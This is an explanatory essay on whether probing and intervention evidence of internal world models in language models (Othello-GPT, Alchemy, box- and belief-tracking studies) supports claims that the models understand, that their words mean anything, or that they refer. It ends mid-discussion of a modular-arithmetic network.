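# Whether Evidence of World Models in Language Models Bears on Understanding, Meaning or Reference

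## What separates understanding, meaning and reference?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. The network splits text into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Every layer revises those lists according to the surrounding pieces, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece. To write, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide training into two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, often over trillions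 of words. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further using sample conversations and human rankings of the model's answers.

Language models are pretrained only on text. Yet researchers have found that, as a model processes a story or a list of game moves, it keeps an internal record of the situation described, such as what is in a chest or which squares of a board hold a piece. Many of them call such a record a world model if the network also uses it to make predictions. Defenders of language models cite these findings to argue that the models understand, that their words have meaning, or that their words refer to real things. Critics often reject all three claims together. Their best-known argument, a story about an octopus, appeared before most of the experiments.

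### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and message each other by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen either island and starts with no English, but it can spot statistical patterns, and in time it predicts very accurately how B will reply to A's messages. Then O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

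O can pass as B in small talk, which mostly needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for B's suggestions. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. It may have noticed that these words appear in the same sort of sentence as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends that reply, which may well satisfy A. Finally, a bear comes after A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon out of them, but O cannot help. If A survived, A would now see through the deception.

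Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. They define form as the observable side of language (marks, sounds, bytes) and meaning as, roughly, the link between an expression and what people intend to communicate with it. They think more text would not help, since O, the octopus in their thought experiment, fails to learn meaning even though it can listen for as long as it likes. They limit the conclusion to systems trained only on form, and allow that photographs, or text in which people have labelled how one passage bears on another, could teach a system some meaning.

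They also tried A's plea on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give quite sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the story's prediction about behaviour now looks wrong, at least for models that have also gone through post-training. Its conclusion about meaning might still be right, because the story treats several separate failures as one. O cannot work out what A's predicament calls for, could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and, according to Bender and Koller, has not learned the meaning of the word "coconut".

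Suppose we change the story slightly so that O, from the messages alone, keeps an accurate running record of A's island: the rope is in the hut, the coconuts lie under the tallest palm, and the bear stands between A and the beach. O could then answer questions that no stock phrase would answer, though it would never have seen a coconut. We can ask whether O understands A's situation, whether "coconut" means anything when O sends it, and whether O's word refers to coconuts. Someone could say yes to one of these questions and no to another without contradiction.

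### Three claims

The understanding claim is that a model understands the situation a text describes. This means grasping what is true in that situation and what follows from it, and on stricter views also why. For example, if a text says that Mary locked the key in the chest and Tom then carried the chest to the cellar, a reader who understands the situation concludes that the key is in the cellar, although the text never states this.

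The meaning claim concerns the words a model produces. A word's meaning is what it contributes to the message of the sentences it appears in. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt a contrast from Hilary Putnam. In their example, ants wandering through sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of an English sentence about the mathematician Peano. The trail has no message of its own, though a passer-by can read one into it. If a friend texted the same words, the text would have a message, even if what the friend wrote was false. Anyone who makes the meaning claim holds that a model's output has a message of its own, as the friend's text does.

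The reference claim is that some of those words pick out actual things or kinds, so that "Paris" in a model's output stands for the city. Reference requires more than meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the terms so that every expression that refers has a meaning, but many meaningful expressions do not refer. For example, "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, while "was born" has a meaning but does not refer to anything.

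The claims are also about different things. Understanding is something a reader or a machine has or lacks, while meaning belongs to expressions. Reference is a relation between an expression and an actual thing, so inspecting the machine could not settle questions of reference without some theory of how words connect to things.

A person can understand a meaningful sentence even if a name in it refers to no actual person. Someone reading a detective novel can work out that the butler could not have been in the library at nine, and can understand every sentence on the page, although the detective never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) counts "Sherlock Holmes" and "Santa Claus" as proper names because they at least purport to refer, though it is questionable whether they refer to anything. Some philosophers hold that "Holmes" names an abstract object, a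 character that Conan Doyle created, but that would still not be a man who lived in London. "London" in the same novel does refer, so one has to settle reference word by word.

A telegraph clerk copies out, letter by letter, a telegram in a language the clerk cannot read. In it, a woman tells her brother that she will reach Budapest on Thursday. "Budapest" on the clerk's copy refers to Budapest, even though the clerk understands nothing of the message. In a simpler example from Lederman and Mahowald, a page of a Shakespeare biography falls out of its binding and into a malfunctioning photocopier. The accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody was trying to pass anything on.

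The telegram's words get their reference from the understanding of the sender and the brother. The case shows that words can refer even when whoever or whatever passes them on doesn't understand them, but a language model composes sentences nobody has written before, so it may not be enough like the clerk for the same to be true of it.

### States and words, words and speakers

The experiments examine a network's internal states, which are different from the words it outputs. A state has content if it represents something and can therefore be correct or mistaken. Millière and Buckner discuss first whether a model's outputs mean anything and then, separately, what its internal states represent. Their grammatical examples show why. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are" rather than "is". Suppose that some pattern of activity inside the model tracks whether the subject is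 singular or plural, and that erasing the pattern makes the model get the verb wrong. The pattern is then a fair candidate for having the content *the subject is plural*, even though no word in the model's output means that.

A system's words can also refer to something the system does not represent. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that only picks single words at random from human writing and copies them. They argue that when it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because it is a copy of a word that did. The program has no internal representation of a poet, and represents little if anything else.

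Bender and Koller anticipated the question about internal states. They grant that neural networks capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but deny that the internal representations are themselves meanings. That denial is open to dispute, but they are surely right that an argument is needed to connect a discovery about a network's internals to a conclusion about its words.

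Reference also needs to be divided into two kinds, and the usual labels for them come from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Speaker reference is a speaker's own act of picking something out. Semantic reference, or word reference, is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. In Kripke's standard example, which Heck quotes in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition*, two men see someone in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The man is in fact Smith. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, as it always does in their language, but in a sense the two men are referring to Smith, since he is the one they have noticed and want to discuss.

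Everyday talk blurs the difference between whom a speaker means and whom her words describe. Heck gave thirty-nine people a story about Grace, a ten-year-old whose neighbour Bob entertains her with made-up stories about his career in professional baseball. Lily, an elderly woman in the same apartments, did play professionally, but Grace has never met her. Heck asked whom Grace is talking about when she uses the phrase "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". All but one chose Bob, although the words describe Lily. Most people seem to take "talking about" as a question about whom the speaker means, at least in a story like this one.

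The question whether a chatbot is "talking about" Paris is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean whether the word "Paris" on the screen refers to the city, or whether the model itself does. What a speaker refers to depends on the speaker's intentions, which Heck treats as common ground in that debate. So anyone who says that the model refers to Paris is committed to its having intentions of some sort. Saying that the word refers to Paris may not carry that commitment, as the photocopier suggests. Mandelkern and Linzen consider only the word, partly because one kind of reference can occur without the other.

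### How authors join the claims

Writers on all sides move from one claim to another, often within a sentence. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, did so in *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch (August 2023). Ng starts from an experiment in which a network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello turned out to encode the position on the board. Ng considers this a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, "that is, they figure out what the world really is like". Ng then says that models trained on human writing no doubt do the same, and so "to some extent, they do understand the world".

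Ng acknowledges that no agreed scientific test for understanding exists and that the question belongs to philosophy. Ng still moves quickly from a record of one board to world models in general, then to knowledge of how the world really is, and then to understanding. The word "world" refers to an eight-by-eight board in the experiment and to everything by the end of the argument. Representing a game's position correctly is some evidence of understanding that game. Whether any state or word in the network is connected to actual things is a separate question, and Ng assumes that connection in the letter without arguing for it. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, list Ng among several researchers who infer human-like understanding from world models, and they reject even that part of the inference.

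Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history of the words in a model's training text may be enough for the model's words to refer. They explain why the topic is of interest by remarking that "meaning (nearly all agree) requires reference". This cannot be true of every word, because "Sherlock Holmes" has a meaning but no referent. They probably mean that a language as a whole requires reference, since a system of signs in which no word referred to anything in the world would arguably not be a language. That claim is reasonable but much weaker, and it allows any given word to have a meaning without a referent.

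Even neutral descriptions of the dispute tend to combine different kinds of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe it as a debate over whether models understand language and also the physical and social situations that language encodes. The clerk's trouble is with the language, but someone who knows the language well can still fail to understand the situation, as when a reader loses track of the plot of a complicated spy novel.

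### When the joining is deliberate

Linking understanding, meaning and reference need not be a confusion, because some theories make a claim about one depend on a claim about another. The clearest example is John Stuart Mill's account of proper names. As Kripke (1979) summarizes it, a name simply refers to its bearer and has no other linguistic function. On this view, for "Paris" to have a meaning is just for it to have a referent. But the view makes it hard to explain what a reader of a detective novel understands by a fictional name such as "Holmes".

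Descriptivists, in the tradition of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, escape that puzzle by pairing each name with a description. "Santa Claus" goes with something like *the bearded man who lives at the North Pole*. Such a name has a meaning whether or not anybody fits the description, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the view's attractions. But on the classical version, a speaker can refer to someone only by thinking of that person under a description that nobody else fits. A classical descriptivist would therefore have to credit the reference of "Budapest" in the telegram to what the sender had in mind, because the clerk had nothing in mind. Classical descriptivism thus removes the tie between meaning and reference in Mill's account, but makes reference depend on what speakers know.

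Other theories tie meaning directly to the mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right that literal meaning requires such intentions, a critic can validly infer from the absence of a suitable mind that the words mean nothing. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, replies that words also get meaning from the language they belong to, whatever their user believes or intends, and that a model's words have meaning only in this way. Reference presents a similar choice, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Either words refer because speakers use them to refer, or speakers can use them to refer because the words already do. On the first view, word reference ultimately depends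 on speaker reference, so the photocopier's words refer only because the biographer used them to refer.

Another family of theories holds that a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, or its inferential links to other concepts. Millière and Buckner report that two defenders of this approach, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, argue that "perpetual motion machine" is perfectly meaningful although no such machine exists. On these theories, meaning is closely tied to understanding, and a term can have meaning without referring to anything.

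Millière and Buckner observe that assumptions like these often go unstated and yet determine which evidence counts as relevant. Suppose a network's activity encodes the contents of a chest in a story. A conceptual-role theorist has reason to be interested, since drawing the right conclusions about the chest is part of having the concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the same result and ask what it has to do with intentions. Someone who thinks "Paris" refers to Paris because of the history of the name would look for evidence of reference in that history, and could ignore the network's internal activity.

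## What do experiments find inside the models?

A year after the octopus story appeared, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) offered an empirical reply to it in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They open with the example of a room with a chest that holds only a key, followed by the sentence "You pick up the key." The text doesn't state that the chest is now empty, but a sensible continuation depends on it, since nobody could then take an apple out of the chest. They wanted to know whether a network trained only on text represents the chest as empty anywhere in its internal activity.

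The experiment is old for the field and its models are far smaller than current ones, but it is still a good introduction to probing and intervention, the two methods that the later work relies on.

### Reading out beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas used two models pretrained on general text, BART and T5. Each has an encoder, which turns a whole text into lists of numbers (one list for each piece of text), and a decoder, which writes a continuation from those lists. The researchers trained each model further on one of two narrow collections.

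Alchemy is a set of instructions that people wrote for handling seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text first describes the beakers in a fixed form (the first has 2 green, the second has 3 red, and so on), then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. The model learns to predict the next instruction. TextWorld is a program that generates text adventure games, and the researchers used it to produce thousands of playthroughs in which a player walks between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. From these, the model learns to write both the player's next command and the game's response. Neither set of training texts includes a separate list of what is where.

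A probe is a much simpler program that tries to read one kind of fact from the model's internal numbers. For Alchemy it works like this. The researchers freeze the model, so that nothing in it can change, and run a text through the encoder. They take the lists of numbers at the words that first describe a given beaker and average them into one list, *h*. They also write out every candidate fact as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 3 red", run it through the same encoder and average again, which gives a list *e* for each candidate. The probe then gives each candidate the score

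*e* · (*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* is a grid of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The candidate with the highest score is the probe's answer. Training the probe changes only *W* and *b*, and the test uses texts from outside the probe's training set.

The probe is linear, so it can do little more than reweight and add up the numbers it receives. It cannot compute what three rounds of pouring do to a beaker. It also receives only the numbers at the words for the beaker's *initial* contents. If it predicts the final contents correctly, those numbers must already reflect the later instructions, which is possible because the encoder processes the whole text together.

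The TextWorld probe is similar, except that it averages over every mention of an object and labels each fact as true, false or unknown. Some facts are unknown because the player may not have opened every door, so the text can fit more than one situation.

| | Alchemy, all beakers right | Alchemy, single beaker right | TextWorld, all facts right | TextWorld, single entity right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
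| Probe on T5 | 14.3% | 75.5% | 53.8% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 7.6% | 75.0% | 48.7% | 95.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.4% | 64.9% | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 0.0% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the commonest final state | 0.0% | 32.4% | 1.8% | 81.8% |

The figures for single beakers and entities are high, but so are the baselines. Ignoring every instruction would get 62.7% of the beakers right, because most instructions leave most beakers unchanged, and guessing without reading the text would get 81.8% of the TextWorld entities right. Compared with the best baseline, the T5 probe removes less than a third of the errors in Alchemy, but in TextWorld it cuts the error rate from 18.2% to 3.1%.

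The probe's whole-state accuracy on Alchemy is close to what independent errors would produce. A probe that got each of seven beakers right 75.5% of the time, independently, would get all seven right about 14% of the time. So this result shows no sign that the model's record of the beakers tends to be right or wrong as a whole.

A breakdown of the probe's errors on BART is more informative, because guessing that nothing has changed is always wrong for a beaker whose contents did change. The probe got 55.4% of those beakers right. Some of those correct answers may be luck, since 63.2% of its wrong answers were "empty", and a probe that tends to answer "empty" will often be right when the instructions are about draining. But the probe, rather than the model, was probably responsible for some of the failures. When the researchers trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from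 the encoder's output, it got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right, compared with 0% when the output came from an untrained network.

Most of the information seems to come from pretraining. A probe recovered the states of 74.1% of individual beakers from T5 without any further training on Alchemy, but only 62.8% from a network trained on Alchemy alone.

### Splicing two situations together

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model might never use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the internal activity thought to encode the information and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

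Li, Nye and Andreas started with two texts that describe the same beakers. One text ends with an instruction that empties the first beaker, and the other with an instruction that empties the second. They ran both through the encoder, then replaced the first text's numbers for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding numbers from the other text. No text they had given the model produced this combination. If the numbers encode what is in the beakers, the spliced version should represent a situation in which both are empty.

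The decoder then wrote continuations from the spliced numbers. A continuation fits a text if it contains no instruction to drain, pour from or mix a beaker that the text has emptied. The researchers used a version of Alchemy with machine-written instructions so that a program could check this. With the splice, 75.4% of T5's continuations fitted both texts. Without it, 37.9% did when T5 was given the text that empties the first beaker, and 29.1% did when it was given the other. For BART, the figures were 57.7% with the splice, and 20.4% and 16.1% without it.

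Even on ordinary texts with one empty beaker, only 93.0% and 87.2% of T5's continuations were consistent with that beaker being empty. If errors about the two beakers were independent, about 81% of continuations would be consistent with both being empty, so the splice worked nearly as well as it could have.

The result also has a weaker interpretation. The next instruction should leave an empty beaker alone, so a crude mark meaning *do not mention this beaker* would produce the same continuations as a record that the beaker is empty. The splice moves everything encoded at those words, so the experiment does not show which one the model uses. Separating them requires a situation in which changing one thing affects other things.

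### A board from a list of moves

The board game Othello provides such a situation. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times in a game. A written record of the game lists only the squares where players put discs (E3, D3, C4 and so on), not their colours or flips.

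Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on such lists and called it Othello-GPT. It started with random weights and no information about how the squares are arranged. Its vocabulary was sixty "words", one for each square on which a player can move. The main training set held 20 million games made of random legal moves. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games did worse, at 5.17%.

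Memorization cannot explain this. The researchers picked one of Othello's four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the network without any game that began with it. On test games, this copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They next trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

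A more powerful probe may be computing the board state itself rather than detecting one the network has already computed, so the interventions matter more here. The researchers picked a square and adjusted the network's internal numbers in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, say from black to white. They repeated the adjustment at several successive layers and let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network scored against the same edited boards.

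The edits also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network therefore could not have learned from its training data which moves tend to follow these boards. A mark meaning *leave this square alone* would not explain the result either, because changing the colour of one disc changes which moves are legal on other squares.

Kenneth Li, the first author, later explained the experiment with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow sits outside a window, hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves of its own. The friends find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their board. When one of them rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concludes that the crow has a model of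 the game that people can read and change, but he explicitly declines to say whether it understands what it hears. Andrew Ng was much less cautious in his letter, which drew on this experiment.

### Mine, yours and empty

Contrary to the original paper's conclusion, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the board record is linear when squares are labelled *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, where "mine" means the colour of whoever moves next. A linear probe with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes on the same network with the labels black, white and empty stayed at about 75%.

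In hindsight, the labels make sense because the rules of Othello are the same for black and white. To predict the next move, a network needs to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, whichever colour they are. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researcher looked for the wrong categories.

The linear record also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single direction (a fixed list of numbers) to the network's activity, rather than making many small adjustments. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

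Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. This complicates the expectation that the network works out the board first and the legal moves afterwards. They suggest that a nearly full board allows shortcuts, since most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. Editing the network's record of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use that record alongside other methods.

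Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, they did so 2.8% to 6.2% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for linear maps from one trained model's internal activity to another's, and found that many pairs aligned closely. The board record is therefore not limited to one small network. Learning English beforehand did not help, and in many cases it made the models slightly worse at Othello.

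### How larger models keep track

A network trained only on Othello moves is very different from a chatbot reading a story. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same methods to models trained on ordinary text, some of them hundreds of times larger than T5. They found something that looks rather different from the board that the Othello network updates after every move.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on a version of the shell game, in which the model must give the final order of a row of objects after a series of rearrangements. None of the models appeared to follow the row move by move, as a person probably would. Some combined neighbouring moves into single rearrangements, then combined those in pairs, and so on, so that three rounds covered eight moves. Others first computed whether the total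 number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the right order among the rest by a similar process of combination.

In both cases, most of the intermediate results are summaries of what a stretch of moves would do to any row, not states of the particular row. The final state can be read from the model, but the model does not compute it by working through the earlier states. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use these methods for situations described in ordinary language.

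Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in models as large as Llama-3.1-405B. In a typical story, two people in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. They found that as the model reads, it gives each person, container and drink an internal number based on the order in which they are mentioned. At the word for a drink, it stores the numbers of the person and the container that go with it. When the question names a person and a container, the model uses their numbers to find the matching drink, and only then retrieves the word.

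The evidence comes from copying a model's activity from one story into another. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In the second story the right answer is "tea", the drink mentioned first. The researchers copied Llama-3-70B's activity at the very end of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it from a late layer, the answer became "tea", as one would expect if the activity already contained the word itself. When they copied it from a middle layer, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The theory predicts this answer because the activity at that layer carries only the instruction to fetch the first drink, and the first drink in the coffee story is beer.

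Such a specific prediction is hard to explain away. However, the tests covered only 80 short stories of one design, and the model had answered correctly on all of them. The researchers also report finding the mechanism when the model processes stories from another collection.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a running record. The test texts describe seven boxes and their contents, then a series of changes ("Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2."), and end with the words "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained two kinds of probe on CodeLlama-13B at that final word. The first predicted which box each object was in, and was right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text (chance was about 12%). The second predicted only whether an object was in the box named at the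 end, and was right almost 90% of the time (chance was 50%). Results were similar in the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

Tang and colleagues conclude that these models leave each piece of information where it occurs in the text and gather the relevant pieces once it is clear which box matters, rather than keeping the contents of all the boxes up to date as they read. This fits the cloakroom ticket analogy well.

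The gathering can go wrong because, when the text removes an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed with no effective link to the box. This works as long as there is only one such object. But suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, which has no hat. Nothing should change, but Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would omit the hat from Box 3's contents. CodeLlama-13B did so in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When the researchers erased the mark from the models' activity, the models included the hat again in 66% and 59% of those failures, respectively.

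Othello-GPT keeps track of a whole board, while a much larger model does not keep track of seven boxes. Part of the reason is probably that any square can matter to the next move in Othello, so tracking the whole board helps with every prediction, whereas most facts in a story never come up again. Tang and colleagues suspect something similar, and add that their texts name every object outright, so the model can always look back for it. BART and T5 had a further advantage because their encoders process the whole text together and can use later words to revise their representations of earlier ones. Llama models cannot do this because they process text from left to right.

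The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, and the evidence about current ones is mainly behavioural. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems into four levels. At the easiest level, a variable keeps its first value; at the second, the value can change; at the third, the new value can depend on the old one. None of the models tested, including closed models from the leading companies, reliably solves even the third level over long sequences. So large models do track situations, often well, but their methods fail in some cases where an accurate running record would not.

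### When does a readable state count as a representation?

Engineers often call any internal pattern that correlates with something a "representation", but philosophers usually require more. Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) proposes three conditions for neural networks that process language: the pattern must carry information about the thing it supposedly represents, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent that thing. Millière and Buckner set out a similar list.

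Millière and Buckner illustrate the last condition with a frog that has a nerve cell that fires when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. If the cell represents whatever makes it fire, then it represents *fly or bee* and is never wrong. To say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, we need a standard for what the cell is supposed to respond to. Many theories take this standard from the state's function, which might come from evolution or, in a network, from training.

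Both of the early experiments meet the information condition, although the evidence is much stronger for Othello-GPT. Probes of Othello-GPT recover nearly every square, while the T5 probe recovers the whole Alchemy state only one time in seven. The probes did far worse on untrained networks that received the same input, so the fact that the state can be computed from the input does not by itself explain the results.

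Othello-GPT also meets the use condition very clearly, since an edit to one disc has the right consequences across the whole board. This holds even if, as later work suggests, the network computes the board with many local rules rather than one procedure. The beaker splice is good evidence that the model uses something stored at those words, but it is unclear whether that is the contents of the beaker or a simple mark to avoid it. The removal marks that Tang and colleagues found make the simpler possibility harder to dismiss.

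It is also harder to judge whether the larger models use these representations. A probe that reads the contents of Box 1 at the word just before the answer may be detecting a representation of the box, or just that the model is about to write "watch". The drink stories give clearer evidence, because the middle-layer swap showed that the model had a pointer to the answer before it had the answer itself.

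Of the conditions, the early experiments address possible error least. Researchers can put Othello-GPT into a state that does not match the game, and it then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board. This mismatch is a mistake if the state's function is to match the position, but the researchers caused it themselves. Millière and Buckner describe a better test, which starts from errors the model makes on its own. Researchers check whether the probe reads a false value in those cases, correct the value, and see whether the output becomes correct. The Othello network trained on championship games would suit this test because about one in twenty of its predictions is illegal.

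Li, Nye and Andreas say they did not establish whether the model's bad continuations in the beaker experiments come from errors in its internal state. When the probe gave a wrong answer, they also could not tell whether the model had the beakers' contents wrong or the probe had misread the model's state.

Oddly, the best evidence of misrepresentation comes from the study that found no running record. In the hat example, the model makes an error on its own, the internal mark wrongly indicates that the hat is gone, and removing the mark often corrects the answer. This is close to the test that Millière and Buckner describe. But the mark might mean only *do not write "hat"* rather than *the hat is gone*, and an instruction cannot be false, so it would not misrepresent anything.

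*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions close to Harding's on information and use but does not require that misrepresentation be possible. Harding requires this because representation is supposed to explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. The paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so a test for representation can leave out misrepresentation. On this view, Othello-GPT's record of the board already counts as a representation. It also meets Harding's stricter test if training gives it the job of matching the position, which is plausible for a network trained only to predict legal moves.

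Some networks trained only on sequences of symbols seem to represent the situations those sequences describe. The evidence is strong for Othello-GPT and reasonable, though patchier, for models that read stories about boxes and drinks.

The objects that the models represent in the story experiments are invented, including the seven beakers in Alchemy, the computer-generated chests, keys and apples in TextWorld, and the beer and coffee poured by a waiter. A state can still have the content *the chest is empty*, and can be right or wrong about the story. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the general point that whether something is represented does not depend on whether it exists. But when T5 writes "the chest" in a TextWorld game, the words refer to no actual chest, however accurately the model represents its contents.

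## Does tracking a situation amount to understanding it?

Mary switches on the kettle while the heater is running, and the kitchen goes dark. People who hear about this can understand it to different degrees. A small child knows that the lights are out. A flatmate who has seen it happen before can predict that the lights will go out again if Mary resets the fuse and leaves everything switched on. An electrician understands that the lights went out because the kettle and the heater together draw more current than the circuit allows. The electrician can therefore work out what would happen in cases that have never come up, for example that a toaster would have had the same effect as the kettle.

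A person can have one of these grades of understanding without another. Sailors used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them, and geologists can explain earthquakes that they cannot predict. Understanding a language is also separate, since an electrician who speaks no English may understand Mary's kitchen perfectly.

A record of what is in a chest, or of which squares are taken, is evidence that a network has something like knowledge of the facts. The interventions show that the record also supports some prediction. People who deny that this amounts to understanding usually mean the kind of understanding the electrician has, or an understanding of language.

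### Three accounts of understanding a language

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Rishi Bommasani and over a hundred colleagues at Stanford University, sets out three accounts of what it is to understand a language.

On the internalist account, understanding language means retrieving the right internal representations in response to words. Someone who understands "the chest is empty" forms a representation of an empty chest on hearing it. On the referentialist account, understanding means being in a position to know what it would take for sentences to be true, so that one could check "the chest is empty" against a situation. On the pragmatist account, it means being disposed to use the language in the right way, which includes drawing the right inferences and making sensible replies. Pragmatists require no particular internal representations and do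 not treat truth and reference as fundamental.

World-state evidence bears most directly on the internalist account because it concerns internal representations, which internalists require for understanding. They can still dispute whether the representations are the right ones. For a referentialist, internal states matter as a means to an ability. T5 can check the sentence against its record of the chest, but only within a situation described to it in text. Bender and Koller's octopus would fail a test with actual coconuts even if its internal records were accurate.

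For a pragmatist, whether a system understands language depends on how it uses it, and current chatbots use English very well. Internal states could still matter as evidence, because a disposition to use language well extends to cases nobody has tried yet. If a model answers questions about a chest by using an internal record of it, that is some reason to expect good answers to unfamiliar questions too.

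### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz make the most developed case that findings about internal mechanisms show understanding. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", divide this kind into three tiers, and look for a mechanism behind each.

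Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. The main example is a pattern of activity that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity in terms of a few active units out of a very large number. The unit for this pattern responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named the bridge, described it, did so in another language or showed a picture of it. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, even giving it as the answer when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

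State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts. Some, such as Michael Jordan having played basketball, are fixed, and a model stores them as weights that lead from one pattern to another. Others change as the input goes on, and for these Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT's record of the board.

Principled understanding connects facts to an underlying rule. One example is a small network that Neel Nanda and others trained on sums that wrap round at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorized its training examples and failed on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

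The researchers worked out how. The network turns each number *a* into an angle, *a*/113 of a full turn. It combines the sines and cosines of two angles using the formulas that schools teach for adding angles, and this gives the angle for *a* + *b*. Going past a full turn takes care of the wrapping. Each candidate answer *c* then gets a score of roughly

Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where the sum runs over five different values of *k*. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1 alone, the numbers next to the correct answer would score 0.998, which is too close for a reliable choice. A larger value such as *k* = 40 gives those neighbours −0.61 but gives high scores to some wrong answers further away, so the network needs several values together.

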